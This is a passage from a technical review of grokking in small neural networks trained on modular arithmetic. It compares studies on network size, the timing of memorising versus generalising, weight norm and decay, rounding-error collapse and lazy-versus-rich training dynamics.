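*When Data Falls Short* (2025) raises a related objection by showing that grokking doesn't require a falling weight norm. Its networks generalised on modular addition and subtraction without weight decay while their norm kept rising. This is weaker evidence against the efficiency explanation, because the theory compares the norms of two circuits only at equal logits, and logits can keep growing when nothing restrains the weights.

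## Experiments that vary the size of the network

Changing the number of weights is the most direct test of an argument about parameter counts. In the simple version of the argument, a network too small to store its training answers can fit them only by learning the rule, so its training and test accuracy should rise together. Once a network is large enough to store the answers, it can memorise them first and generalise later, so grokking should appear from that size upwards.

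Song and Ye trained thousands of small transformers to find the size at which grokking begins. Grokking did appear as the networks grew, but only when they were well above the size that should be enough to memorise the answers.

### Where the answers should fit

Their networks have two layers and one attention head. They read a division problem as four tokens: a, a division sign, b and an equals sign. Song and Ye varied the network's width d, the number of values that represent each token, from 10 to 1,000. The parameter count is

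$$P = 32d^2 + (2p+9)\,d$$

The first term counts the parameters in the attention and feed-forward layers. The second consists almost entirely of the embedding and output weights for the individual symbols. The main sweep covered the ten primes from 97 to 139, with ten seeds at each size. Each run trained on half of the division table for at most 5,000 epochs.

For p = 113, the 6,328 training answers contain about 43,300 bits. At the measured capacity of 0.785 bits per parameter, they should fit once the network has

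$$P \approx \frac{43{,}300}{0.785} \approx 55{,}200$$

parameters, which corresponds to a width of 38. This is a high estimate of the threshold. The 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris's group measured in their transformers would put it at only 12,000. It is also an extrapolation, since the largest network in the capacity measurements had about 20,700 parameters.

### Room to memorise without a delay

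The smallest networks learned neither the training pairs nor the test pairs within 5,000 epochs. They had enough weights to represent a rule, since even a network of width 10 has 5,550, and the hand-built sine network adds modulo 113 with 2,260. But training didn't find such a compact solution in that time.

For several primes, including 113 and 139, the smallest networks that got nearly every answer right had slightly fewer parameters than the predicted threshold. By this measure, they were too small to store all the answers, so they must have used some of the table's structure. This part of the prediction holds, but only for a narrow range of sizes, between networks that fail and the threshold.

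The prediction fails above the threshold, where networks with room for every training answer still generalised immediately. Song and Ye define the onset of grokking as the smallest size at which all ten seeds have a delay, even of a single epoch. A power law they fitted to the ten observed onsets gives an onset of about 140,000 parameters for p = 113, two and a half times the threshold. At width 62, with 137,578 parameters, the shortest delay among the ten seeds was two epochs.

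The random-label control helps to explain this. With random examples in place of the division table, a network of width 56 has about twice the parameters it should need, yet two such networks took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs to fit their training sets. At widths 50 and 52, also well above the threshold, none of the four runs succeeded within 30,000 epochs. A formula that Song and Ye fitted to their results predicts that a network of width 56 should reach 99% test accuracy on division after about 230 epochs. A network of this size may be able to store the division answers, but it learns the rule long before it could finish doing so.

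### A race between memorising and generalising

Song and Ye compare two times at each network size. The memorising time is the number of epochs a network needs to reach 99% training accuracy on random data. The generalising time is the number it needs to reach 99% test accuracy on division. Both get shorter as the network grows, but the memorising time drops faster, so the two curves cross.

The size at the crossing and the size at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988 over the ten primes. Adding the crossing also improved the fit of a model based on the capacity threshold alone and of one based on p alone. But grokking typically began at a size about 32% below the crossing, so the crossing predicts how the onset size changes from prime to prime better than it predicts the onset size itself.

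This offset has no agreed explanation. Requiring a delay in every seed should push the onset towards larger networks, and so should the slightly lower test threshold, which shortens the measured delay. The observed onset is instead shifted towards smaller networks. One possible reason is that a real table is easier to fit than random answers. In the experiments by So, Lee and No, a partly learned rule already helped networks fit their training set. If the same happens with division, training accuracy would reach 99% sooner than the control suggests, and a delay would appear in smaller networks.

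In the control, the questions are random as well as the answers, so each input is four random symbols instead of a valid division problem. The two training sets contain the same number of bits, but one may be harder to fit than the other.

The way Song and Ye scored accuracy is a bigger concern. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a network's internal values during training. They recorded training accuracy throughout each epoch with dropout on, but test accuracy at the end of the epoch with dropout off. When they scored the random-label runs with dropout off too, the measured memorising times fell by a factor of two to fourteen, with the largest drop in narrow networks. Some of the immediate generalisation in small networks may therefore come from the scoring, which makes training accuracy appear to rise later than it does. Scoring both accuracies the same way across the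 whole sweep would show how much.

Most delays near the onset are also tiny. In one network of width 128 at p = 113, scored with dropout off throughout, training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and test accuracy at epoch 95. The ratio is less than two, whereas it was about a thousand in the division run of Power and colleagues. The sweep shows where a consistent delay first appears, which may not be where dramatic grokking begins.

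*Model Capacity Determines Grokking through Competing Memorisation and Generalisation Speeds* (Song and Ye), an earlier conference version of the work, made the stronger claim that grokking emerges close to the crossing. The later version reports a correlation with a systematic offset, which describes the data better.

### Why larger networks memorise faster

The memorising time depends mainly on how full the network would be. If K is the number of bits in the training answers and C is the capacity per parameter, the share of capacity they need is

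$$f = \frac{K}{CP}$$

When Song and Ye plotted the memorising time against f, the results for different primes and network sizes fell roughly on one curve. They fitted these two formulas:

$$T_{\text{mem}} = 2.94\,e^{15.5 f}, \qquad T_{\text{gen}} = 8.02\times 10^{8}\; p^{-0.452}\, P^{-1.11}$$

For p = 113, they give the following times.

| Parameters | Share of capacity needed | Memorising time (epochs) | Generalising time (epochs) |
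|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 55% | 15,000 | 270 |
| 150,000 | 37% | 880 | 170 |
| 200,000 | 28% | 210 | 120 |
| 250,000 | 22% | 90 | 97 |

The formulas cross at about 240,000 parameters, somewhat above the crossings in the measured curves. The largest memorising times in the table are probably too low, because Song and Ye left out runs that didn't finish within the time limit. In the range they used for this fit, more than half of the random-label runs didn't finish.

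The p² count therefore still matters, but differently from the simple prediction. As the table grows, memorising becomes slow long before it becomes impossible, because K grows as p² log p at a fixed training fraction and the memorising time grows exponentially with K/P.

Song and Ye suggest that the exponential comes from interference between stored answers. The answers share weights, so a change that corrects one of them disturbs others, which the network then has to repair. In their simplified model, each of the n stored examples blocks c randomly chosen directions out of the P in which the weights can move. The expected share of an attempted update that survives, measured by its squared length, is

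$$\left(1-\frac{c}{P}\right)^{n} \approx e^{-nc/P}$$

For p = 113, c is set to 114, one for each wrong output that the correct one must score higher than. With 6,328 examples, a network with 200,000 parameters keeps about 2.7% of each update and one with 400,000 keeps about 16%, so the larger network should memorise about six times as fast.

Across the ten primes, this model gives exponents between 11.6 and 15.4, compared with the fitted 15.5. The agreement is encouraging, but Song and Ye made the comparison after seeing the data, and the blocked directions in a real network aren't random or independent. They have no similar derivation for the generalising time, and their simplified models don't reproduce how it depends on either p or the size of the network.

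That dependence on size may not apply to other designs. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, Kataria trained two-layer networks without attention in 384 configurations and found that the grokking time scaled as width to the power −0.27, so doubling the width would cut it by only about 17%. Doubling the parameters of Song and Ye's transformers cuts it by more than half. Kataria's exponent is based on only three widths, but Song and Ye also found weak effects of width in their two-layer networks, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.27. If generalising hardly speeds up with size, then once memorising becomes faster than generalising, it should stay faster over a much wider range of sizes.

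### A largest modulus for consistent grokking

A larger modulus p gives the network more to memorise, so the network must be larger to memorise quickly. But a larger network also generalises sooner. Together, the two formulas imply that above some value of p, no network of any size memorises before it generalises.

To find that modulus, write the formulas as T_mem = Be^(γf) and T_gen = Ap^a P^(−b), set them equal, take logarithms and let x = γf. This gives

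$$x - b\ln x = R(p), \qquad R(p) = \ln\frac{A p^{a}}{B} - b\ln\frac{\gamma K}{C}$$

The left side is at least b(1 − ln b), about 1. The right side is about 2.1 at p = 113 and falls as p rises, reaching 1 at p ≈ 168. At that value of p, the two curves touch without crossing, at about 1.8 million parameters. For any larger p, generalising is faster at every network size according to the formulas, so no network should grok consistently. Refitting the formulas to resampled sets of the ten primes gave a 95% range of 149 to 193 for this limit on p.

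Song and Ye then trained networks on larger primes that they hadn't used for the fit. The range of sizes with consistent grokking shrank as p rose, and at p = 193, 197 and 199 they found no size at which all ten seeds had a delay. The limit of 168 was not exact, however, because five network sizes still grokked consistently at primes above it: three at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191.

Requiring a delay in all ten seeds is also strict, because delays at these primes become short and unreliable but don't disappear. At p = 197, a network with about 3.3 million parameters had a delay of one or two epochs in eight seeds and none in the other two, so it doesn't count as consistent grokking.

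Direct measurements give less support to the explanation. Song and Ye measured both times at eleven primes from 149 to 197, using ten network sizes and five seeds. The measured curves crossed at all six primes above 168, where the formulas allow no crossing. In 77 of 106 cases (73%), the order of the two times matched the presence or absence of consistent grokking.

The prediction that consistent grokking becomes rarer is well supported, but the exact figure of 168 is not, partly because it depends heavily on how Song and Ye fitted the memorising time. Their formula comes from networks whose training answers needed at least 22% of capacity, but the memorising and generalising curves touch at about 7%. In networks that were only 3.6% full, the measured memorising time was 17 epochs, while the formula gives about five. Song and Ye also fitted all the runs that finished, which gave a constant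 of 12.1 and an exponent of 11.1. With the same generalising formula, this second fit would put the limit at about 117, which is clearly too low, since networks grokked consistently at p = 139.

Another test changed the amount of training data but not p. The formulas imply that consistent grokking should return at p = 197 if the network has fewer answers to memorise, and it did. Consistent grokking began at about 760,000 parameters when the network trained on 40% of the table, at about 210,000 with 30%, and at about 110,000 with 25%. A large modulus therefore doesn't prevent grokking by itself, because grokking depends on how long the network takes to store the training answers compared with how long it takes to learn the rule.

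The same comparison may explain why the p = 401 transformers of Nanda and colleagues generalised immediately when trained on 30% of the table. Even if those networks had room to store their training answers, memorising may have been slower than learning the rule. The comparison would also fit the shorter delays at larger moduli in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*.

### Other training settings

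Song and Ye repeated the comparison with other tasks and training settings, but often couldn't locate both the crossing and the onset. The table gives the number of combinations of prime and setting for which they located both.

| What varied | Usable cases | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction, 30% to 70% | 14 of 25 | 0.98 |
| Weight decay | 19 of 42 | 0.81 |
| Learning rate | 6 of 25 | 1.00 |
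| Addition and division | 6 of 10 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication and division | 6 of 10 | 0.89 |
| Scale of the starting weights | 5 of 15 | 0.70 |
| Depth | 2 of 25 | too few to calculate |

The crossing and the onset of grokking remain linked in most of these sweeps, but the gap between them varies. Grokking began about 59% below the crossing for addition, and 78% below it under one weak setting of weight decay. Predicting the onset in a new setting would therefore require measuring the gap there first. In the sweeps over weight decay, learning rate and task, adding the crossing also did not detectably improve a model that already included the prime and the setting.

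The results for depth and starting weights are inconclusive. Other research shows why depth is hard to isolate. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* trained fully connected networks on 20% of the addition table modulo 97. Four of the five networks with two hidden layers grokked, but none of the five with four layers did. Three of the five with eight layers grokked, but these networks were also twice as wide and had shortcut connections between layers to stabilise training.

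The four-layer networks never fitted their training pairs, so their failure isn't evidence that deeper networks tend to memorise rather than generalise. Four-layer networks of twice the width, with a higher learning rate and weaker weight decay, grokked in all five runs. Changing the depth can therefore change whether training works, which hides any effect of the parameter count.

### Earlier sweeps over network size

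Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023) described the idea of a race before these measurements were made. In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, they proposed that networks learn different patterns at different speeds, and that making a network larger has similar effects to training it for longer. They trained two-layer transformers of various widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps. Test accuracy became nearly perfect only at larger widths than training accuracy did. They called this model-wise grokking because the delay appears as network size increases instead of as training continues.

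This may not contradict Song and Ye, even though their smaller networks generalised immediately. Every network in the earlier sweep had the same number of steps, so the wider ones may just have got further in training. The weight decay was also only 0.00001, compared with 1 in Song and Ye's main experiment. Some of the networks that had only memorised by step 400,000 might have generalised later. Davies and colleagues described the speeds without measuring memorising separately, so we can't tell from their sweep whether the time to memorise and the time to generalise cross.

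Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured memorising separately in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained one-layer transformers on the full table for addition modulo 113, with random answers in place of the real ones, and measured how many answers a network of each width could fit. To match real addition, they gave a + b and b + a the same random answer. As expected, wider networks could memorise more.

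Wider networks also needed fewer examples to generalise. About 3,000 training pairs were enough for nearly perfect test accuracy at width 64, compared with about 4,000 at width 32. The critical dataset size therefore depends on the network as well as the task, which a count of p² alone doesn't predict.

With 2,600 training pairs, test accuracy rose with width at first, fell to zero between widths 24 and 40, and then recovered. Huang and colleagues explain this with the two measurements. Very small networks can't memorise all the pairs, so they have to learn part of the rule. Medium networks can memorise everything, and with so little data, memorising is more efficient. In larger networks, learning the rule is more efficient. With 4,000 or 5,000 pairs, memorising was never the better solution, and accuracy rose steadily with width.

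They tested this explanation by making the rule harder while leaving the amount to memorise unchanged. When they replaced a + b with (a + b)² and trained on 3,000 pairs, test accuracy dropped to zero at width 24. It had only dipped on ordinary addition with the same number of pairs.

Their smallest networks support the first half of the simple prediction. A network of width 8, with 3,000 pairs to learn, first memorised some of them and got every test pair wrong. In some runs it then began to generalise, and training and test accuracy rose together. The weight norm rose during this change, whereas it usually falls in grokking. That suggests the network learned the rule because it couldn't reduce its training loss any other way, rather than because weight decay favoured a smaller norm. Results varied widely across five seeds, though, so limited capacity doesn't guarantee that a network will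 learn the rule.

Huang and colleagues' scheme does not include a network that could memorise everything, has plenty of data and still generalises immediately. Their networks of width 32 to 64 fitted 2,000 to 4,000 pairs within a few epochs, so memorising always came first. Song and Ye trained their networks on 6,328 pairs at the same modulus. The larger number of pairs makes memorising slower and the rule easier to learn, which could explain why their networks generalised immediately even at sizes large enough to memorise every pair.

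### Arithmetic and facts in the same network

If small networks generalise because they can't memorise, they should do well on arithmetic and badly on arbitrary facts, and large networks should do the opposite. Barron and White (2025) report this pattern in *Too Big to Think*. They trained transformers of four sizes on sums and differences of single digits, on the capitals of 50 places, and on both together. They held out the four questions that combine 5 and 7 (5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5) and asked each model all four, ten times each.

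| Parameters (arithmetic only) | Held-out answers right after arithmetic only | Capitals right after capitals only | Held-out answers right after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 of 40 | 8% | 0 of 40 |
| 5,260 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 19,940 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |
| 10.63 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 |

The table matches the prediction closely, but the evidence is weak. The 40 attempts cover only four questions, and each network's score is its best from regular checks that included those questions. The largest network trained with a learning rate a thousand times lower than the other networks used. It got no held-out question right even after 1.5 million steps, but that was a single run with an even lower learning rate.

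The smallest network hadn't learned arithmetic in general either. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those where both numbers had a single digit, it solved none of the additions and fewer than 5% of the subtractions. Barron and White therefore call its success narrow extrapolation.

It's also doubtful that the smallest network lacked the room to memorise. The 196 training problems were sums and differences, each with 19 possible results, so the answers contain at most about 830 bits. At the low rate of 0.785 bits per parameter, 1,460 parameters can store about 1,150 bits. That rate comes from a different kind of training and may not apply here. Still, the network may have learned the pattern because storing the answers was slow, as in Song and Ye's transformers, rather than impossible.

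Training the networks on both tasks provides less evidence than it seems to. The three larger networks had already failed on the held-out problems when they trained on arithmetic alone, so adding the capitals can't be why they failed. The smallest network got only 31% of all sums and 2% of the capitals right, which suggests that it had too few weights for the combined task.

In a more informative version, Huang and colleagues mixed 3,000 addition pairs with a subtraction task that had random answers, so that the network had to learn a rule and memorise at the same time. Small transformers that could learn addition when it was the only task now got almost no unseen sums right. Test accuracy rose only in networks about 1,570 times larger than addition alone had required. Each result is the best of three runs, and the larger networks had more layers as well as wider ones.

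Huang and colleagues suggest that a network can learn the rule only if it has capacity left over after memorising the random answers. If so, the size at which networks begin to generalise should grow with the number of random answers, but doubling that number from 3,000 to 6,000 hardly changed it. Smaller networks could generalise when the two tasks had separate parameters, which suggests that the obstacle is interference through shared weights rather than a simple lack of capacity.

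## Experiments on weight norm, weight decay and starting conditions

The race that Song and Ye measured can explain why a network memorises first, but not why it later moves away from a solution that already fits every training answer. In the parameter-count argument, weight decay pushes the network towards the rule because the rule should need a smaller weight norm to produce the same logits. If so, the norm should fall as networks generalise, and keeping it high should hinder generalisation.

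### The norm at which networks generalise

The trade-off between training loss and weight size is easiest to see in a task simpler than modular addition. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network to read 30 binary digits and report whether the first three contained an odd number of 1s. The network first memorised its 1,200 training sequences, using all 30 digits. Its training loss rose slightly just before it generalised, because its weights shrank and it became less confident in the right answers. They then trained more than a thousand networks with different settings. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised. More weight decay produced grokking, still more produced immediate generalisation, and too much prevented any learning.

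The norm also falls when networks learn modular tables. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tracked it in 20 networks trained on modular addition or division. Fourteen had a real delay between memorising and generalising, and in all fourteen the norm was lower at generalisation than at memorisation. The median ratio was 0.42, so the squared norm, which weight decay penalises, fell by about 82%. The norm at memorisation didn't predict when a network would generalise (the rank correlation was 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster generalised sooner. Weight decay could be driving both the falling norm and the generalisation separately, so this doesn't show that one causes the other.

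Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, found that the weight norm at grokking varies surprisingly little. They trained fully connected networks on modular addition and recorded the norm when test accuracy reached 90%. At p = 59, the norm stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. The number of training pairs more than doubled over that range, so the norm should have risen if stored answers still made up much of it.

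The norm did rise with the modulus, roughly as p^0.38:

| Modulus | Pairs in the table, relative to p = 29 | Norm at grokking | Squared norm, relative to p = 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 1 | 42 | 1 |
| 41 | 2.0 | 48 | 1.3 |
| 59 | 4.1 | 55 | 1.7 |
| 79 | 7.4 | 61 | 2.1 |
| 97 | 11.2 | 67 | 2.5 |

Even the squared norm grows more slowly than p, and far more slowly than the table. This is consistent with a rule whose weight norm comes mainly from giving each symbol its own weights. But these networks already answered 90% of unseen pairs correctly, so the figures mostly measure how much weight the rule needs, and they don't test whether the weight needed for memorising grows as p². Testing that would require measuring the norm of networks trained on random labels at several moduli, at equal logits.

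The weight norm at grokking varied with the strength of weight decay, so it is not a fixed property of the rule. At p = 59, the norm was about 63 with weak weight decay, 55 with the standard setting and 49 with three times the standard setting.

*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* makes a broader claim from less data. It compares five networks of the same width at p = 97, some with attention and some without, and finds that they grokked at similar norms, with root-mean-square weights between 0.016 and 0.025. A network with ReLU units and one with GELU units (a smoothed version of ReLU) grokked at almost the same value, although the ReLU network's delay was 6.9 times as long. The study concludes that the activation function changes how fast the norm falls but not the level it must reach.

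That comparison is confounded because the GELU network had twice the weight decay. At equal weight decay, the ReLU network's delay was only 3.3 times as long as the GELU network's. Each figure also comes from a single run. Two transformers with different weight decay grokked at 0.025 and 0.016, which does not suggest a common threshold. Architecture had a moderate effect on timing. With the best weight decay for each, the average delay for transformers was 1.9 times that for fully connected networks, though their results varied widely.

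### Holding the norm in place

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the correlation between weight norm and grokking as widely observed but the norm's causal role as unclear. To address this, Truong and colleagues let a network memorise its training set, then rescaled all its weights after every step to hold the total norm at a chosen value. Norm could still shift between layers. Each comparison used the same starting weights and training pairs.

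The networks generalised at every norm in the main experiment, but took much longer at higher norms. The table gives the median number of steps they took, with each fixed norm shown as a multiple of the norm at which the same network usually groks.

| Held norm | Fully connected network, p = 59 | One-layer attention network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
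| 1.30 | 27,925 | not tested |

For the fully connected network, the times up to a multiple of 1.25 closely follow

$$T_{\text{grok}} \propto e^{7.6\rho}$$

where ρ is the multiple. Each extra tenth of the usual norm roughly doubles the time. Truong and colleagues repeated the experiment at p = 41, 53, 59 and 71 and found nearly the same exponent each time. An eightfold change in the learning rate mattered much less, changing the time by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2.

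Several controls support the claim that weight norm affects when networks grok. Rescaling at every step didn't cause the delay, since networks held at their usual norm grokked at about the usual time. Rescaling once and then training without further rescaling had little effect, because training soon restored the norm. Holding the norm low sped up grokking, but no more than stronger weight decay did, so only the delay at high norms is new evidence.

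The result rules out a fixed norm that a network has to fall below before it can generalise. It counts less against the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues. When the experimenter fixes the norm, weight decay can't reward a smaller one, but the network can still lower its loss by getting larger logits from the same norm, which favours the more efficient circuit. A higher norm may slow the change to generalising because the logits are already large and the training loss has little further to fall, although Truong and colleagues don't derive their exponent from any such mechanism.

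The effect also has limits. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which rescales internal values to a standard size and so cancels changes in the scale of earlier weights. With layer normalisation, the total norm at grokking was no longer regular, and no single norm controlled the timing. On a task like that of Pearce and colleagues, where the answer depends on a few of many digits, weaker weight decay reproduced every effect of holding the norm high.

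### Generalising while the norm rises

*When Data Falls Short* describes networks that generalised without weight decay while their weight norm rose, so a falling norm isn't essential. However, these networks learned arithmetic modulo 107 partly from the output probabilities of a teacher, a second network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113. Without the teacher, a network trained on 30% of the table didn't grok within 15,000 steps unless it had weight decay. The teacher may have pushed the networks towards the rule, as weight decay usually does.

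Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) give a cleaner counterexample in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*. They trained a network with 100 hidden units on 90% of the addition table modulo 23, using plain gradient descent and no weight decay. The network grokked, and its weight norm rose during training. They saw the same pattern at other small moduli and take it as evidence against the claim that the generalising solution needs a smaller weight norm.

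The usual defence of the efficiency account, that the logits grow along with the norm, is weaker here because Kumar and colleagues used squared loss. Squared loss gives every output a fixed target, so scaling the outputs beyond those targets doesn't lower the loss. The table is also tiny, and storing its 476 answers might require a smaller weight norm than implementing the rule. If it does, the network should have kept its stored answers according to the parameter-count argument, but it didn't.

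#### When rounding errors stop training

Researchers more often observe that networks without weight decay memorise and never generalise. Nanda and colleagues found no sign that such a network had formed the rule. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) traces this kind of failure to the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

To turn logits into probabilities, the computer adds up the exponentials of all the scores. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves it at exactly 1. A wrong answer whose logit is 16 below the right one contributes less than that. Once all the wrong answers are this far behind, the computed loss is exactly zero and the gradient through the correct answer vanishes. Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. (*Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) distinguishes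 this rounding error from a related one, in which very small numbers underflow.)

Prieto and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. On larger training sets, the networks began to generalise but stopped when the collapse began. With 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and the networks generalised further. When the networks were trained on 40% of the table, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved.

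They then replaced the exponential with a function that grows only in a straight line:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & x < 0\end{cases}$$

With this change, the same network grokked on 40% of the table without weight decay, and its norm rose substantially. Grokking therefore requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm.

The logits become so large because scaling up the weights still lowers the loss after a network has fitted its training set. Prieto and colleagues measured the direction of the updates in this stage and found that they pointed largely along the existing weights, especially in the output layer. They therefore removed that part of the gradient:

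$$\nabla_\perp L = \nabla L - \frac{\theta^\top \nabla L}{\theta^\top\theta}\,\theta$$

The remaining updates are at right angles to the weights, so they change the direction of the weights but barely change their norm. A transformer trained this way on subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no period of memorising first.

Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay works mainly by counteracting the scaling. At first, larger logits reduce the loss by more than they increase the weight penalty, so the network scales up and generalisation is delayed. Later the two effects balance, and only changes in direction can still reduce the total. In the efficiency account, weight decay has a different role, which is to favour the solution that needs the smaller weight norm. But their method of removing the delay keeps the norm nearly constant, and a network with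 a constant norm can lower its loss only by producing better logits from that norm. Their result is therefore also what we would expect from the efficiency account.

#### The defenders' reply

Varma and colleagues reply that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits, and this has some mathematical support. Earlier theory shows that, in ReLU networks without bias terms, gradient descent on cross-entropy keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the norm, even after the network has fitted the training set. The norm can rise throughout, as long as the lead rises faster than it would from scaling up the weights alone.

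*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks on modular addition eventually generalise perfectly without weight decay, though gradually instead of in a sharp jump. Rounding errors would often end such a slow process before it had any visible effect. The results of Prieto and colleagues are therefore a problem for the claim that weight decay is necessary, but they make the defenders' reply more plausible. That reply still does not cover the squared-loss network at p = 23, because this theory is about cross-entropy and similar losses.

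### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar and colleagues offer a different explanation for the delay. They propose that a network first fits the training set in the kernel regime, where it generalises badly on an operation table, and can learn the rule only later, when its features change. Researchers often call the two stages "lazy" and "rich" training.

While a network is in the kernel regime, its output is close to a straight-line approximation around its starting weights w₀:

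$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The approximation holds while the weights stay close to their initial values. Grokking should therefore require a network that can fit its training answers with very small weight changes, initial features that suit the task badly, and enough data to learn better features but not so much that training and test loss fall together.

#### Turning the delay up and down

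The account suggests that the delay can be controlled by multiplying the network's output by a constant α. If α is 100, the weights need to move only about a hundredth as far to produce the same change in output, so the features hardly change while the network fits its training set. To keep the comparison fair, Kumar and colleagues subtract the network's starting output and divide the learning rate by α², so that early training runs at the same speed for every α.

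They worked this out on a task in which each input is a list of D random numbers and the answer is the square of one weighted sum of them. A kernel method needs a number of examples proportional to D², while a network that learns features needs only about D. When the training set size was between the two, a large α produced a long delay and a small α removed it. Making the starting features less suitable also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn good features instead of relying on mediocre ones.

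The same control worked on the modulo-113 transformer of Nanda and colleagues, even though it has attention, cross-entropy loss and weight decay. With α at 0.15, the delay almost disappeared. Weight decay and α had opposite effects on the delay. At α = 0.5, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed it, and raising α to 1.4 brought it back.

Large starting weights have much the same effect as a large α. In the two-layer networks that Kumar and colleagues studied, doubling the starting weights was about equivalent to quadrupling α. They argue that earlier researchers linked grokking to a large starting norm because large weights keep a network in the kernel regime. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a result of poor starting conditions and adds that larger target values and smaller inputs also shorten the delay. Both force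 the weights to change more, relative to their starting values, before the network can fit its training set.

#### How long the kernel regime lasts

Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem for networks with large starting weights and small weight decay. Suppose the starting weights are α times a standard set, where α now measures the size of the weights and no longer that of the output. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks them, so after time t their scale is about

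$$\alpha e^{-\lambda t}$$

In a network with L layers, a small turn in the direction of the weights changes the output in proportion to the Lth power of this scale. While the scale is large, a tiny turn is enough to fit every training answer, and the features stay as they were. This stops working when the scale has fallen to about 1, which happens at

$$t \approx \frac{\ln \alpha}{\lambda}$$

Lyu and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very large α, the network matches a kernel method just before this time. Just after it, the weights meet the standard conditions for the largest margin between right and wrong answers at a given weight norm. These conditions are necessary for the best solution but don't guarantee it. The proof covers binary classification and regression, and requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU.

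In their clearest example, they gave a model 5% of the entries in a 97 by 97 table of ordinary, non-modular multiplication, with the products scaled to lie between 0 and 1. In the kernel regime, the theory predicts that the model copies the visible entries and their mirror images and fills the remaining gaps with zeros, which makes it a lookup table. Each row of the full table is a multiple of every other row, and the solution with the smallest norm can use this to fill the gaps. With α = 10, the model fitted the visible entries in about ten steps, but its test loss fell only after about a million. The formula gives 230,000 steps, which is the right order of magnitude for a result that is exact only in the limit.

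On addition modulo 97, a ReLU network trained on 40% of the table behaved similarly, fitting the training pairs within a million steps and generalising after roughly ten million. At its settings, weight decay alone takes five million steps to shrink a weight to about a third of its size, so slow shrinking would produce a delay of this length. Larger starting weights and weaker weight decay both lengthened the delay.

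The theorem also implies that a late change can do harm. Lyu and colleagues built a classification task that suited the kernel solution better than the later one. The network reached 100% accuracy on both training and test examples, but much later its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50%, which they call misgrokking. A preference for small norm helps only if the small-norm solution is the right one for the data.

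### Starting with a better representation

If slow feature learning causes the delay, a network that starts with useful features should generalise at once. For modular addition, the obvious features are positions on a circle. Pearce and colleagues gave a 20-weight network a circular embedding, but it isn't a fair test because the network could never have memorised its training pairs.

Kumar and colleagues ran a closer test on their squared-sum task. They worked out the final weights mathematically and found that mixing a small amount of them into the random starting weights was enough to remove the early rise in test loss that marks grokking on this task.

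However, a network may have good features and not use them. Pearce and colleagues found a small network, trained without weight decay, that began to generalise and then switched to memorising even though it still had its periodic embeddings.

Prieto and colleagues removed the delay on modular addition by replacing each one-hot vector with a random 14-digit binary code, which contains no information about the rule. Training and test accuracy then rose together, without weight decay. They argue that shorter inputs make the answers harder to memorise. The network still had about 68,000 weights, enough to store its 5,108 training answers even at the low rate of 0.785 bits per parameter. The result therefore fits the race between memorising and generalising better than a simple lack of capacity. It also shows that the delay depends on how the numbers are encoded as well as on the size of the table.

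Whether an efficient solution has a small norm can depend on how the weights are arranged. Pearce and colleagues trained a network for p = 67 that builds its input and output weights by multiplying pairs of smaller matrices. When they merged each pair into one matrix and trained the merged weights directly, the network never generalised, even with weight decay. The merged network could compute the same functions, but its generalising solution has a high norm.

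One likely reason is that penalising the two factors of a matrix favours a product with few independent directions, and a rule with a few frequencies needs only a few directions. The multiplication-table model of Lyu and colleagues relies on this effect. The failure isn't general, since their ReLU network for modular addition had no such factors and still generalised. But the failure does show that weight decay doesn't favour a solution just because it has few parameters.

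### Where the explanations agree and differ

Slow feature learning and circuit efficiency explain different things, so both can be right. Varma and colleagues assume that the generalising circuit develops slowly, and the kernel regime offers a reason. Their efficiency argument explains why a network with weight decay moves to the rule and stays there. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) combines the two. In its analysis, the network quickly reaches the kernel solution, then slowly drifts towards weights with a smaller norm while fitting the training set equally well.

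The two versions differ on ungrokking, in which a network loses the rule after an experimenter removes data, as the efficiency theory correctly predicted. The version of Kumar and colleagues gives no reason to expect this, because the network has already learned its features and they still fit every remaining pair. The version of Lyu and colleagues can accommodate it, because its late phase favours small norms and storing a handful of answers may require a smaller norm than the rule does.

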